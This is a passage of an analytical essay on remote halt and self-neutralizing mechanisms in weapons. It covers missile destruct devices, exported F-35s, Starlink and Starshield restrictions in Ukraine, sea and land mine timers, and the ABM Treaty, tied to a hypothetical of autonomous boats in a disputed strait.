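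Bundy's remark suggests that a president would instead want $a$ to be zero, whatever the other numbers were. This view has some merit, because the calculation holds $q$ fixed, but Soviet leaders might have been readier to start a war if they thought, even wrongly, that they could blow up American missiles in flight.

Retired submarine commanders had more practical objections to remote destruction. Frankel found them extremely uncomfortable with it, mainly because it would make the weapon more complicated and less reliable. They were "implacably opposed" to permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a crew from firing without a code from higher command. The Navy still had none of these locks on its ships in 1990. When Frankel made the commanders choose, they somewhat preferred remote destruction to the locks. A destruct signal acts only after launch, so it would not prevent a captain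 from firing as a lock can.

A destruct system could also encourage the boldness discussed earlier. It would give a president about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether a reported attack was real. Frankel notes that this makes a threat to launch on warning more credible. He considers the objection that leaders might "play chicken" with missiles they could still destroy, but thinks the previous 40 years of history make it unrealistic. He may be right about deliberate bluffing, but a president could also launch in response to a warning, intending to destroy the missiles if it proved false. The other side would see the missiles on radar and might retaliate before the president destroyed them.

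### What happened after 1990

In February 1990 Sam Nunn, chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, called on the Pentagon to overrule the services and develop ways to destroy or recall missiles after launch. The Air Force and the Navy still objected that an adversary could use such a mechanism to neutralize an American strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). Nunn replied that a country trying to build a missile shield in space ought to be able to build a secure radio link. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who advised on arms control, thought it was time at least to find out whether engineers could build such a mechanism without compromising security.

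Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, set up a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, which reported in 1992. One of its study groups assessed destruct devices for American ballistic and cruise missiles, and later for short-range missiles and bombs. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) lists the five resulting options: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. (Nunn now co-chairs NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.) "Bi-national" suggests that Moscow might have had some part in the arrangement, which would make this option the closest known official forerunner of an adversary-recognized command. But the summary does not explain the term, and much of the report remains classified.

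The same committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the Navy did get them. NTI reports that installation on the ballistic-missile submarines was completed in 1996 or 1997, but finds little public information about what became of the destruct devices. So the Navy ended up with the safeguard that Frankel's submariners had liked less. Cost is a likely reason, since Frankel expected locks to be much cheaper. Another may be that a lock works before launch and leaves no receiver for an enemy to attack during flight.

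Proposals for destroying missiles in flight continued in the early 2000s. According to a brief note by Cole (2001), Nunn proposed self-destruct devices in 2001 for the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, as a cheaper and more effective protection against stray launches than missile defence. In 2003 two RAND researchers, David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz, listed destruct-after-launch mechanisms among ten options for making American and Russian nuclear forces safer. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher 2004) proposes that the United States begin consultations on them within a year but deploy a system only after five to seven years, once other steps had improved relations.

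Mosher seems to have preferred another item on the list. At a seminar described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), he singled out sensors around missile silos that would send their readings to a monitoring centre in the other country. These sensors would let a rival see that no missile had left, without giving it a way to stop one.

Much less is public about Soviet and Russian missiles. Nunn said in 1990 that the Soviets lacked the technology for sophisticated fail-safes and suggested that the United States might share some of its own. Kirkpatrick's committee likewise recommended transferring selected safety technologies case by case. Steve Andreasen writes in his chapter of Moniz and Nunn's Biden-era report, *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, that nobody can recall American or Russian ballistic missiles once they are fired. Russia may still have a destruct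 device, because Moscow would have reasons to hide one. But a hidden device could not serve Frankel's purpose of convincing the country under the missile that it was safe.

Ernest Moniz and Nunn asked the Biden administration to re-examine destruct devices as part of a new review of nuclear safeguards. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, no similar review had taken place for three decades. Congress required one, which ended in 2024. NTI does not give the findings but reports that Congress received a briefing.

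Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, wrote that year that the United States still had no way to stop a nuclear missile after launch. They want a device to do this included in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman missiles, and argue that two generations of officials have badly underestimated how well engineers can protect it. They would use a one-way link, with codes programmed just before launch. The main technical limit they identify is that hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio for the last minute or so of flight. They acknowledge that the scheme works only if nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

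That condition is hard to guarantee. *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (Lewis and Unal, 2019) reports that President George W. Bush asked the US military and intelligence services to infiltrate the supply chain of North Korea's missiles, and mentions claims that American hacking made a North Korean test fail in 2012. Lewis and Unal do not know whether the attacks worked or were mostly a bluff. They argue that if a government merely believes its missiles have been hacked, it can lose confidence in them and might fire them early for fear of losing them. Malicious code might sit in a missile's controls for years, and after a failed launch the owner may never learn whether the cause was an attack or a design flaw. An American official who knows of such operations has good reason to worry about a built-in destruct receiver, much as a country that imports its weapons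 may worry about a switch that the supplier controls.

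## Switches held by arms suppliers and network owners

Governments that had bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter, faced this worry in public in March 2025. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* recounts that after President Trump announced a halt to military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, a rumour spread that the United States could also disable fighters it had sold abroad. The rumour seems to have begun on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

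Switzerland's defence ministry replied on 7 March that nobody could block the F-35s by interfering with their electronics, and that the country needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) took the denial as a sign of real concern among allies. A government that had built a secret switch would say the same thing, so the denial proves little. But TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, which collected the statements, found no evidence of a switch.

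That month, Canada and Portugal said they might reconsider the F-35. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* notes that neither government mentioned a kill switch. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited the "geopolitical environment".

### Spare parts and software

A supplier can weaken an exported F-35 without a hidden switch. Dnes.bg's *Страх в Европа*, a Bulgarian article, argues that the buyer's dependence on American software, maintenance and data links gives the supplier this power. The American logistics system ALIS forecasts repairs, tracks parts and handles mission-planning data, and a cloud-based successor, ODIN, is replacing it. Buyers also need updated mission data, which help the jet recognize threats such as enemy radars.

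Withholding spare parts disables weapons slowly. For illustration, suppose an air force has 36 jets and no spare parts in stock, and each week without deliveries grounds 5% of the jets still flying. It would have 34 jets after one week and nine or ten after half a year. The supplier could decide a long war this way, but it could hardly stop a battle that had already begun. A halt command has to work within seconds, so the owner would have no time to find a way around it.

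Buyers can also prepare for slow pressure. Finland negotiated a reserve of F-35 spare parts that most other operators lack, a defence researcher says in Realtid's *Myten om F-35:s ”kill switch*. Finland also builds front sections for the jet and can assemble its engines, which gives it something to withhold in return. In February 2026 a Dutch minister claimed that owners could "jailbreak" the F-35 like a phone, according to iDNES.cz's *Neviditelné stíhačky F-35 se dají jailbreaknout jako telefon. Prohlásil to nizozemský ministr*. That would presumably mean running software the manufacturer had not approved.

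### What the buyers did

Most buyers kept the F-35. Denmark decided in October 2025 to expand its planned fleet from 27 to 43, even though Trump wanted to take Greenland from it. Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* (2026) also reports that Finland received its first jets on home soil in September 2026, Poland received its tenth in October, and Portugal was again seriously considering the F-35 alongside European fighters.

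Because of the price, Switzerland is likely to get about 30 jets instead of the 36 it agreed to buy. Larson (2026), in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*, explains that inflation and contract problems pushed the programme over budget, and that a parliamentary committee found the supposedly fixed price had never existed.

Some of this evidence is weak. Finland and Poland signed their contracts years before the rumour, and cancelling would have left them short of fighters. Denmark's decision is stronger evidence because it came after the rumour, when the country's supplier was also threatening Danish territory. Danish leaders evidently thought 16 more jets were worth the extra dependence, though they may also have hoped to please Washington.

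Building a fighter at home or with closer partners instead is slow and often fails. FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter* argues that governments increasingly prize domestic technology and that nobody could start a programme on the F-35's scale today. It also reports that France and Germany have nearly wrecked their joint fighter project by arguing over who builds what.

The F-35 therefore shows that a state may accept some foreign control over its weapons, but in return the state gets a fighter it could not easily obtain otherwise. In the inequality, South would get only a chance of stopping an unwanted clash in exchange for risking a harmful halt. Its boats would fight just as well without the receiver, so it can refuse the halt command and keep the boats.

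### The reported cut near Kherson in 2022

In Ukraine, outsiders have repeatedly weakened weapons that were already in use. The Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk reportedly told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav in the Kherson region. A Reuters investigation reported this in July 2025, citing three unnamed people, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

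SpaceX staff turned off more than 100 terminals. Drone feeds went dark, long-range artillery lost its targeting support, and Ukrainian troops failed to encircle the Russians at Beryslav. Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive* adds that SpaceX disputes the report as inaccurate. During the outage Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, as The Asian Age (2025) relates in its copy of the Reuters text. (A separate story about Starlink coverage of Crimea dates from the same month.)

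Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that Musk acted out of fear of nuclear escalation. If so, he stopped an attack because he thought the war was about to grow, which is roughly what a neutral keyholder would do in a third-party-keyed design. But he stopped only one side, without its agreement. The shutdown definitely harmed Ukraine, and its benefit is unverifiable because nobody can know whether the advance would have made nuclear use more likely.

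### Russia's smuggled terminals

By early 2026 Russian forces were also using Starlink, with terminals bought on the black market in Central Asia. They mounted antennas on Geran attack drones so that operators could steer them in flight, and used the drones to strike supply roads, trains and, reportedly, rocket launchers. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then asked SpaceX for help.

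SpaceX made terminals in Ukraine restart if they moved faster than about 90 km/h for two minutes (72 km/h in another report), which broke the link to a drone in flight. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers six kilometres in two minutes, so the rule disrupted long flights but could allow short ones. SpaceX also began to limit access to a "whitelist" of verified terminals. On 1 February, Musk said the steps against unauthorized Russian use had worked (TechSpot, *Russian forces thrown communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*, 2026). On 4 February, Russian military bloggers wrote that front-line troops had lost access.

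Ukraine attacked soon afterwards and retook more than 200 square kilometres in what The Insider's *No connection* calls its most successful offensive since summer 2023. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, linked the gains to poor Russian communications. A Russian deputy defence minister admitted that the terminals had not worked for about two weeks but denied any effect on drones, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX restricts Russian Starlink access as ISW links move to Ukrainian gains*.

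It is hard to say how much of the advance the cut-off explains. Russian troops were also losing access to the messaging service Telegram around the same time. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, thought neither service was irreplaceable. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the Starlink cut-off was already weakening Russian strikes at longer ranges but was unlikely to end the campaign against Ukrainian supply lines. By mid-February Russian shelling had picked up again, mostly against positions that Russia had mapped long before. Ukrainian analysts quoted in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* said Russian units were relying far more on radio, which is easier to intercept.

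This episode comes closer than any other in the war to a halt triggered by an enemy. At Ukraine's request, a third party disabled the links to Russian drones, and Ukraine advanced while Russia was still looking for replacements. An officer who opposes a halt command expects this sequence. But Russia had never agreed to the arrangement, and nothing obliged Ukraine to hold its fire in return.

### The speed caps on Ukraine

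SpaceX's limit on moving terminals also applied to Ukraine's own ordinary Starlink terminals. For fast drones, Ukraine used Starshield, a military-grade version that SpaceX provides under US government contracts.

On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when moving faster than about 160 km/h. One unit first blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink still worked. It warned others in time to save some drones, but failures elsewhere led to the loss of drones worth millions of dollars, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek report. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian officials say the link had held at about 400 km/h before the cap. Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026)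 reports that one unit flew no missions for three days.

Full speeds returned by 24 October, but Ukrainian drone units say the cap came back on 10 November over Russian-occupied areas. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* explains that slower drones are easier to shoot down, so pilots need more of them for each target, and that interceptor drones have little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered ones.

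Nobody has established who ordered the limits on Starshield in Ukraine. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who blamed the president's staff. Musk at first said that the US government controls Starshield, and Trump denied giving the order. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Musk himself had imposed the limits. In November SpaceX told Kyiv that there were no restrictions and that the trouble was "some kind of technical issue", but President Zelensky rejected that explanation (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Ukraine had good reason to doubt it, because in October its specialists had tested terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union without losing the link (Сега, 2026, *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна*).

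The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the October cap, calling it a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, fears a privately held switch for much the same reason that Ukraine does. In a letter quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), he warned that the committee could not fund government systems that the government did not fully control.

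A purpose-built halt command could avoid part of this confusion. If a digitally signed message stopped the southern boats, South would know at once which key had signed it and could rule out the weather as the cause. It still would not know whether the northern government had approved the message or someone had sent it with a stolen key.

### Other networks, and drones that need none

Ukraine's reaction to the earlier cuts resembles Denmark's decision to buy more F-35s. Ukraine used Starlink more after 2022 because terminals were easy to get and a subscription cost $500. The army knew it could lose the link but kept using it because it was so useful.

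The 2026 caps made alternatives more urgent, but the existing ones are poor. Ukrainian pilots use mobile phone networks, which Russia can jam more easily, and chains of drones that relay radio signals, which are expensive and often delay the video. Some teams use the Israeli satellite provider HiSKY, whose service requires specialists on hand during missions. Changing a drone's communications often means sending it back to the factory.

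A Ukrainian company, Himera, and a Danish one, GomSpace, are testing a small satellite, launched on a SpaceX rocket, for a future Ukrainian network. TechRadar's *Ukraine takes bold step toward satellite independence following Starlink disruption* (2026) casts doubt on whether such a network will replace Starlink. Berliner Zeitung's *Wie die Ukraine ihre Verteidigung unabhängiger von den USA machen will* predicts that Kyiv will have no alternative before 2028. The European Union's constellation should be fully in service in 2030.

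Switching to a new network can also mean accepting its owner's conditions. According to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*, the terms of OneWeb, a British-French service, do not allow drone attacks, and OneWeb has about 650 satellites, compared with roughly 11,000 for Starlink.

The other option is to make drones less dependent on a link. ČT24 reports that Kyiv responded to the caps by successfully testing its own guidance system. *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russia is developing its own satellite network and AI-guided drones that hunt without satellite navigation.

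A drone that finds its own target could still carry a halt receiver. A halt signal could be as short as Frankel's destruct codes, so it would not need the fast, steady connection that steering by video takes. The owner is more likely to be the obstacle, because an army that has just paid to free its drones from one outsider's control will be reluctant to let another outsider halt them.

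## Mines and torpedoes built to become harmless

States have been much more willing to build a halt into a weapon when no outsider can trigger that halt. The clearest example is the sea mine, which attacks without further human action once laid. Mines are far cruder than the boats in the strait, because they cannot distinguish a destroyer from a trawler. But they caused a related problem more than a century ago, when they kept sinking ships that the mines' owners did not want to sink.

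Hague Convention VIII of 1907, published online by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, set design requirements for mines and torpedoes. Under Article 1, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

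### How a mine disarms itself

A typical anchored mine of the period was a buoyant steel case cabled to a heavy weight on the seabed. Soft metal horns stuck out of the case, each containing a glass tube of acid. When a hull bent a horn, the glass broke and the acid activated a small battery, whose current set off the charge.

A moored mine floats and pulls upwards on its cable, and the tension can hold a switch closed against a spring. If the cable snaps, the spring opens the switch and current can no longer reach the detonator. A drifting mine has no cable, so it needs a clock, or a plug that slowly dissolves and lets in water until the mine sinks. A torpedo can carry a valve that floods it when its engine stops.

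Rust or marine growth can make any of these parts stick, but an enemy cannot disable them by jamming radio signals, because they don't need a signal. That is an advantage over a halt command, which fails if its signal does not arrive.

An enemy can still trigger one of these halts. Minesweepers tow a wire fitted with cutters, which severs the mine's mooring. The mine floats to the surface, supposedly harmless, and the crew sinks it with gunfire. But the enemy has to sail into the minefield and cut the cables one by one, whereas a stolen code could stop every boat in the strait at once. Strategic Air Command had the same worry about destruct devices.

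### What Britain and Germany wanted in 1907

Britain wanted the conference to abolish floating mines and restrict anchored ones. China, which had been neutral in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, supported Britain and said that mines had killed hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors during the war, according to The Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907).

In August the Dutch proposed that navies could lay anchored mines in an area of active operations if the mines became harmless within two hours. Britain accepted the proposal, but Germany resisted it with support from Austria and Russia. Colonist's *The Peace Convention* (1907) also relays a London *Times* warning that if Germany prevailed, a belligerent could scatter mines wherever it liked and leave them to threaten merchant ships for months or even years.

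Britain voted for a Colombian amendment that would have allowed belligerents to use mines only to defend their own coasts. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the British Parliament that the German and Austro-Hungarian delegates had objected that attack and defence were hard to tell apart (Hansard, 1914). The member who questioned him said the amendment had won by sixteen votes to fifteen, but it did not become part of the convention.

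The British delegate, Ernest Satow, called the result inadequate and said Britain would not accept it as final (Dominion, *Submarine Mines*, 1907). Several governments also attached reservations. Germany and France, for example, rejected Article 2, which forbids mining an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant ships.

Britain had the largest navy and the largest merchant fleet, so it had the most to lose from mines and little need of them. Germany had a weaker navy and could use mines to keep British ships at a distance. Fleet size doesn't fully explain each country's position, however. Russia sided with Germany over the two-hour limit, but The Spectator (1907) reported that both Russia and Japan wanted to prohibit unanchored mines entirely. Both had lost battleships to mines a few years before, which may have shaped their views as much as fleet size did.

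Germany accepted Article 1 even though it fought the tighter limits, probably because the article took away little of military value. A mine that has broken loose no longer guards a harbour and may drift into the ships of the navy that laid it. A torpedo that has missed is just as useless. Even under the one-hour rule, a retreating fleet can drop mines in front of its pursuers. The two-hour limit on anchored mines would have taken away far more, because it would have disabled a minefield while it was still needed.

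In this respect a halt command is more like the Dutch proposal than like Article 1. It would stop the boats in the middle of a fight, when their owner is least willing to lose them.

### The world wars and Hormuz

The convention took effect in 1910, but under its own terms it applied only if every state in a war had joined. Russia had not, so the convention did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War. It has not strictly applied in any war since.

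The convention's limits on where navies could lay mines worked poorly. A German ship began mining the waters off Suffolk the day after Britain entered the war in August 1914. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area that November, and in 1918 British and American ships laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. In the Second World War, Germany used magnetic mines that lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel hull passed overhead. The convention didn't apply to these because it covers only contact mines.

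It is harder to establish how reliably mines disarmed themselves, and drifting mines endangered shipping in both wars. Yet the design rules outlasted the treaty's formal force. Lawyers and naval officers completed the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, in 1994. It keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines and still requires torpedoes to become harmless at the end of their run.

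Iran's mining of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 shows why a state might itself benefit from mines that become harmless. Iran laid mines from small boats after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. According to ABP Live's *Iran ‘Loses Track’ Of Mines Planted Under Hormuz, Reopening Delayed*, American officials told the New York Times during the later ceasefire talks that Iran could not find all of the mines and that some had been able to drift. The article adds that Iran was thought to lack the equipment to clear them quickly. Iran's foreign minister said that ships could pass "with due consideration of technical limitations", which the officials took as a reference to the mines.

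This account comes from Iran's enemies, and Tehran later claimed that it alone knew where the mines were. Iran also had other reasons to keep the strait closed. It shut the strait again within hours of the ceasefire because of Israeli strikes on Lebanon, according to The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz*. But if the officials were right, Iran could not fully reopen the strait even when it wanted to. US Central Command declared the transit routes clear only in late August, after four and a half months of work, according to Kazianis (2026), *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*. Mines that expired after a few weeks would have prevented much of the delay and clearance work.

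### Landmines with a timer and a battery

In 1996 states agreed on similar rules for landmines in Amended Protocol II, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The strictest requirements cover anti-personnel mines that an army fires from artillery or drops from aircraft, since nobody can fence or accurately map such a field. At most 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked and guarded area.

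The usual back-up is the battery. A mine that needs electric power to fire cannot fire once its battery is flat, even if its self-destruct timer has failed. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the back-up fails with probability $r$, the rule requires

$$0.10 \times r \leq 0.001$$

so $r$ can be at most 1%. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain intact after 30 days and up to ten could still be live after 120. The real number could be higher if the failures are linked, for example because one factory made a bad batch of circuits.

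The protocol let governments delay these requirements for up to nine years for mines they already had. China and Pakistan, which held large stocks of older mines, did so. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea never joined the protocol.

The mechanisms also do not always work as promised. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Pentagon put the chance of one of its anti-personnel mines remaining active after its set period at six in a million. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that opposes landmines, cites a US government audit which found that self-destructing mines had failed 150 times more often in the Gulf War than the military had reported. A navy should therefore be cautious about any peacetime test figure for $e$, the chance that a halt works.

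A timer also doesn't protect anyone who comes across the mine before the time runs out. In March 2026, images from near Shiraz in Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines, which can destroy themselves after hours, days or weeks. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* reports that one killed a man who had picked it up near his car.

### Timers survive changes of policy

American landmine policy has changed repeatedly since 2020. President Trump cancelled an Obama-era rule that limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. President Biden largely restored the limit in 2022, then agreed in 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine, as the Stimson Center recounts. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits again.

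The United States kept the timers through these changes in policy. Hegseth's memorandum, from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, orders a new policy with no geographic limits. But its interim rules still require every activated landmine, even the hand-laid mines that the protocol treats more leniently, to destroy itself within 30 days and to carry a back-up. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) had already set the same rule, and said some mines would last only two hours or 48 hours.

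Both documents also encourage the armed services to look at barriers that an operator can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes. Switching them off would be a signalled halt, though only the owner could send the signal. The services may buy such systems "where feasible and affordable", while the timer is compulsory. Neither document mentions a fear of hacking, so cost may explain the difference.

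European governments have been leaving a more demanding treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. These were the first withdrawals from the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

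Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) argues that the treaty does not allow this, and that Ukraine is violating it by producing and using new mines, some of them delivered by drone. The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined recently.

The five countries that left the landmine treaty all border Russia or lie close to it, and they fear an invasion by a much larger army. In TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*, the speaker of the Lithuanian parliament complained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". The United States is much stronger but makes a similar argument for keeping mines. Vic Mercado, a Pentagon official, said in 2020 that they were vital when American troops faced potentially overwhelming forces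 early in a war. The decision to keep mines seems to depend on whether an army expects to be outnumbered where it fights.

None of the five has left Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter from artillery or aircraft must still expire. These governments have abandoned their promise to go without the weapon, but they must still build a halt into some versions of it. A timer restricts them less than a ban, since a 30-day minefield can still delay an invasion, and an army that expects to counter-attack may want to cross the same ground later.

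### What the boats in the strait could borrow

An autonomous boat's permission to fire could expire. Each southern boat, for example, might have permission for one hour, after which an officer would have to renew it. North could not shorten the hour by sending a signal, so the timer would not create a backdoor. North could jam the renewal, but a careful owner would plan for that by choosing a longer period or bringing the boats home.

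Such a timer would hardly affect a clash that lasted five minutes. If the permissions ran out at staggered times, only about one boat in twelve would lose its permission during the fighting. With permissions that lasted a day, it would be about one in 288. In the inequality, $a$ is close to zero, but so is $e$.

The designers could instead start the clock at the first shot and make the whole fleet hold fire after 30 seconds unless an officer told it to continue. In the earlier example, where each round of fire takes ten seconds and multiplies the shooting by 2.25, a 30-second limit on both fleets would stop the growth at roughly elevenfold. But North could then send a cheap decoy, draw a few shots, jam the officer's reply and attack the idle boats half a minute later. A timer short enough to interrupt a flash war therefore lets an enemy halt the fleet without stealing a code. A cap on the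 number of shots has the same weakness, because decoys can use up the shots.

Geographic limits would instead make a clash less likely. If northern boats could not fire south of a certain line and southern boats could not fire north of it, fleets that kept well back from the line would have fewer chances to shoot at each other by mistake. Patell and Guest thought a location rule would be relatively easy to agree on. In a disputed strait, however, the two governments disagree about where the line should run, and a boat just behind it could shoot at opponents whose software prevented them from shooting back. Forged signals could also cause a boat that relied on satellite navigation to register that it had left its permitted area. The boat could check its position with other instruments, though these drift over time or need landmarks.

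Expiry times would be more useful after a ceasefire than during the fighting. Some boats will be out of contact when two governments agree to stop, and a few that keep attacking could restart the fighting. With a one-hour limit, those boats would stop attacking within the hour even if nobody could reach them. South could install the timer without North's agreement and without showing North any code, since it would reduce the risk of South's own lost boats restarting the fighting whether or not North installed one too.

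## The ABM Treaty: leaving oneself open to attack by agreement

Navies gave up little by accepting mine timers, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave up much more in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each promised to leave almost all of its territory undefended against the other's nuclear missiles. An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The interceptors of that period relied on nuclear explosions near the warheads (Burr 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*).

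In the ABM Treaty, two enemies agreed to stay exposed to each other's missiles. The treaty is a weak precedent for enemies agreeing to let each other halt their robot boats, largely because it protected each side's ability to use its own weapons.

### How warheads outrun interceptors

Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined "assured destruction" in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967) as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. If both sides have this ability, neither gains by striking first, but one side's missile defence can take the ability away from the other.

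Suppose, with invented numbers, that North has 200 nuclear warheads and South builds 100 interceptors, each of which destroys its target 70% of the time. If North fires everything, South stops 70 warheads and 130 get through. In general, with $W$ warheads, $I$ interceptors and a success rate of $k$, the number that gets through is

$$W - kI$$

as long as there are at least as many warheads as interceptors. If North thinks it needs 200 to get through, it adds $kI$, or 70 more.

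North could do this without building new missiles, by replacing the single warhead on each of 35 missiles with three that can each hit a different target. Decoys might be even cheaper. If North launched its original 200 warheads alongside 200 dummies that South could not distinguish from them, South would waste half its interceptors on dummies and 165 warheads would get through.

The defence matters much more if South shoots first. If South destroys 90% of North's warheads on the ground, 20 are left, and South can fire five interceptors at each. The chance that all five miss is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, if the misses are independent, so probably no warhead gets through. Interceptors that would stop only part of a full attack could therefore stop an entire retaliation, and North has to worry about that whatever South intends.

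In the 1960s the United States reacted much as North does here, but most of the Soviet defences it was reacting to did not exist yet. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how the Pentagon planned against a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defence better than even the high-end intelligence estimates. It bought missiles with multiple warheads partly for this reason. By the late 1960s the American arsenal could destroy half the Soviet population and 80% of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had decided that destroying a fifth of the population and half of the industry would be enough to deter.

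The argument is weakest on cost. Each of South's interceptors forces North to buy 0.7 of a warhead, so South would win a spending race if an interceptor cost less than 70% as much as a warhead. Time's *The ABM* noted that the case against defences assumes the attacker can always offset them cheaply, and that some experts rejected that assumption. Kenneth Nichols, a retired American general, said that defenders had always found an answer to a new weapon in time (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols*, 1986). But in the 1960s both governments thought that missiles were cheaper than defences.

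### From Glassboro to the negotiating table

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, thought this was a poor reason to leave people undefended. In London in February 1967 he accused the Americans of a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he argued that perfect defences in every country would neutralize nuclear war, and that money saved on defence would only go into offensive weapons. He also conceded that one side's defences stimulate the other side's offence, and said ABM systems were so costly that he did not want to develop them.

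In public he was firmer, telling reporters in London that defensive systems could not be considered a cause of arms races. Six days later the party newspaper Pravda reported that he was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Anderson (1967), in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, took this report as a first hint that Moscow might negotiate.

President Johnson met Kosygin that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, and over lunch had McNamara make the case against missile defence. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused much more tension than ABMs, and that he would agree only if the two sides considered both kinds of weapon together. McNamara said that was what he was proposing. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department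 of State* also records Kosygin's view that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the Vietnam War went on.

That August a Soviet diplomat said privately that Johnson had made a mistake in asking McNamara to speak before such a large audience. The memorandum recording this remark, held by the National Security Archive, also suggests that the Soviet government had been arguing about ABMs at length and that many of the objections came from the military.

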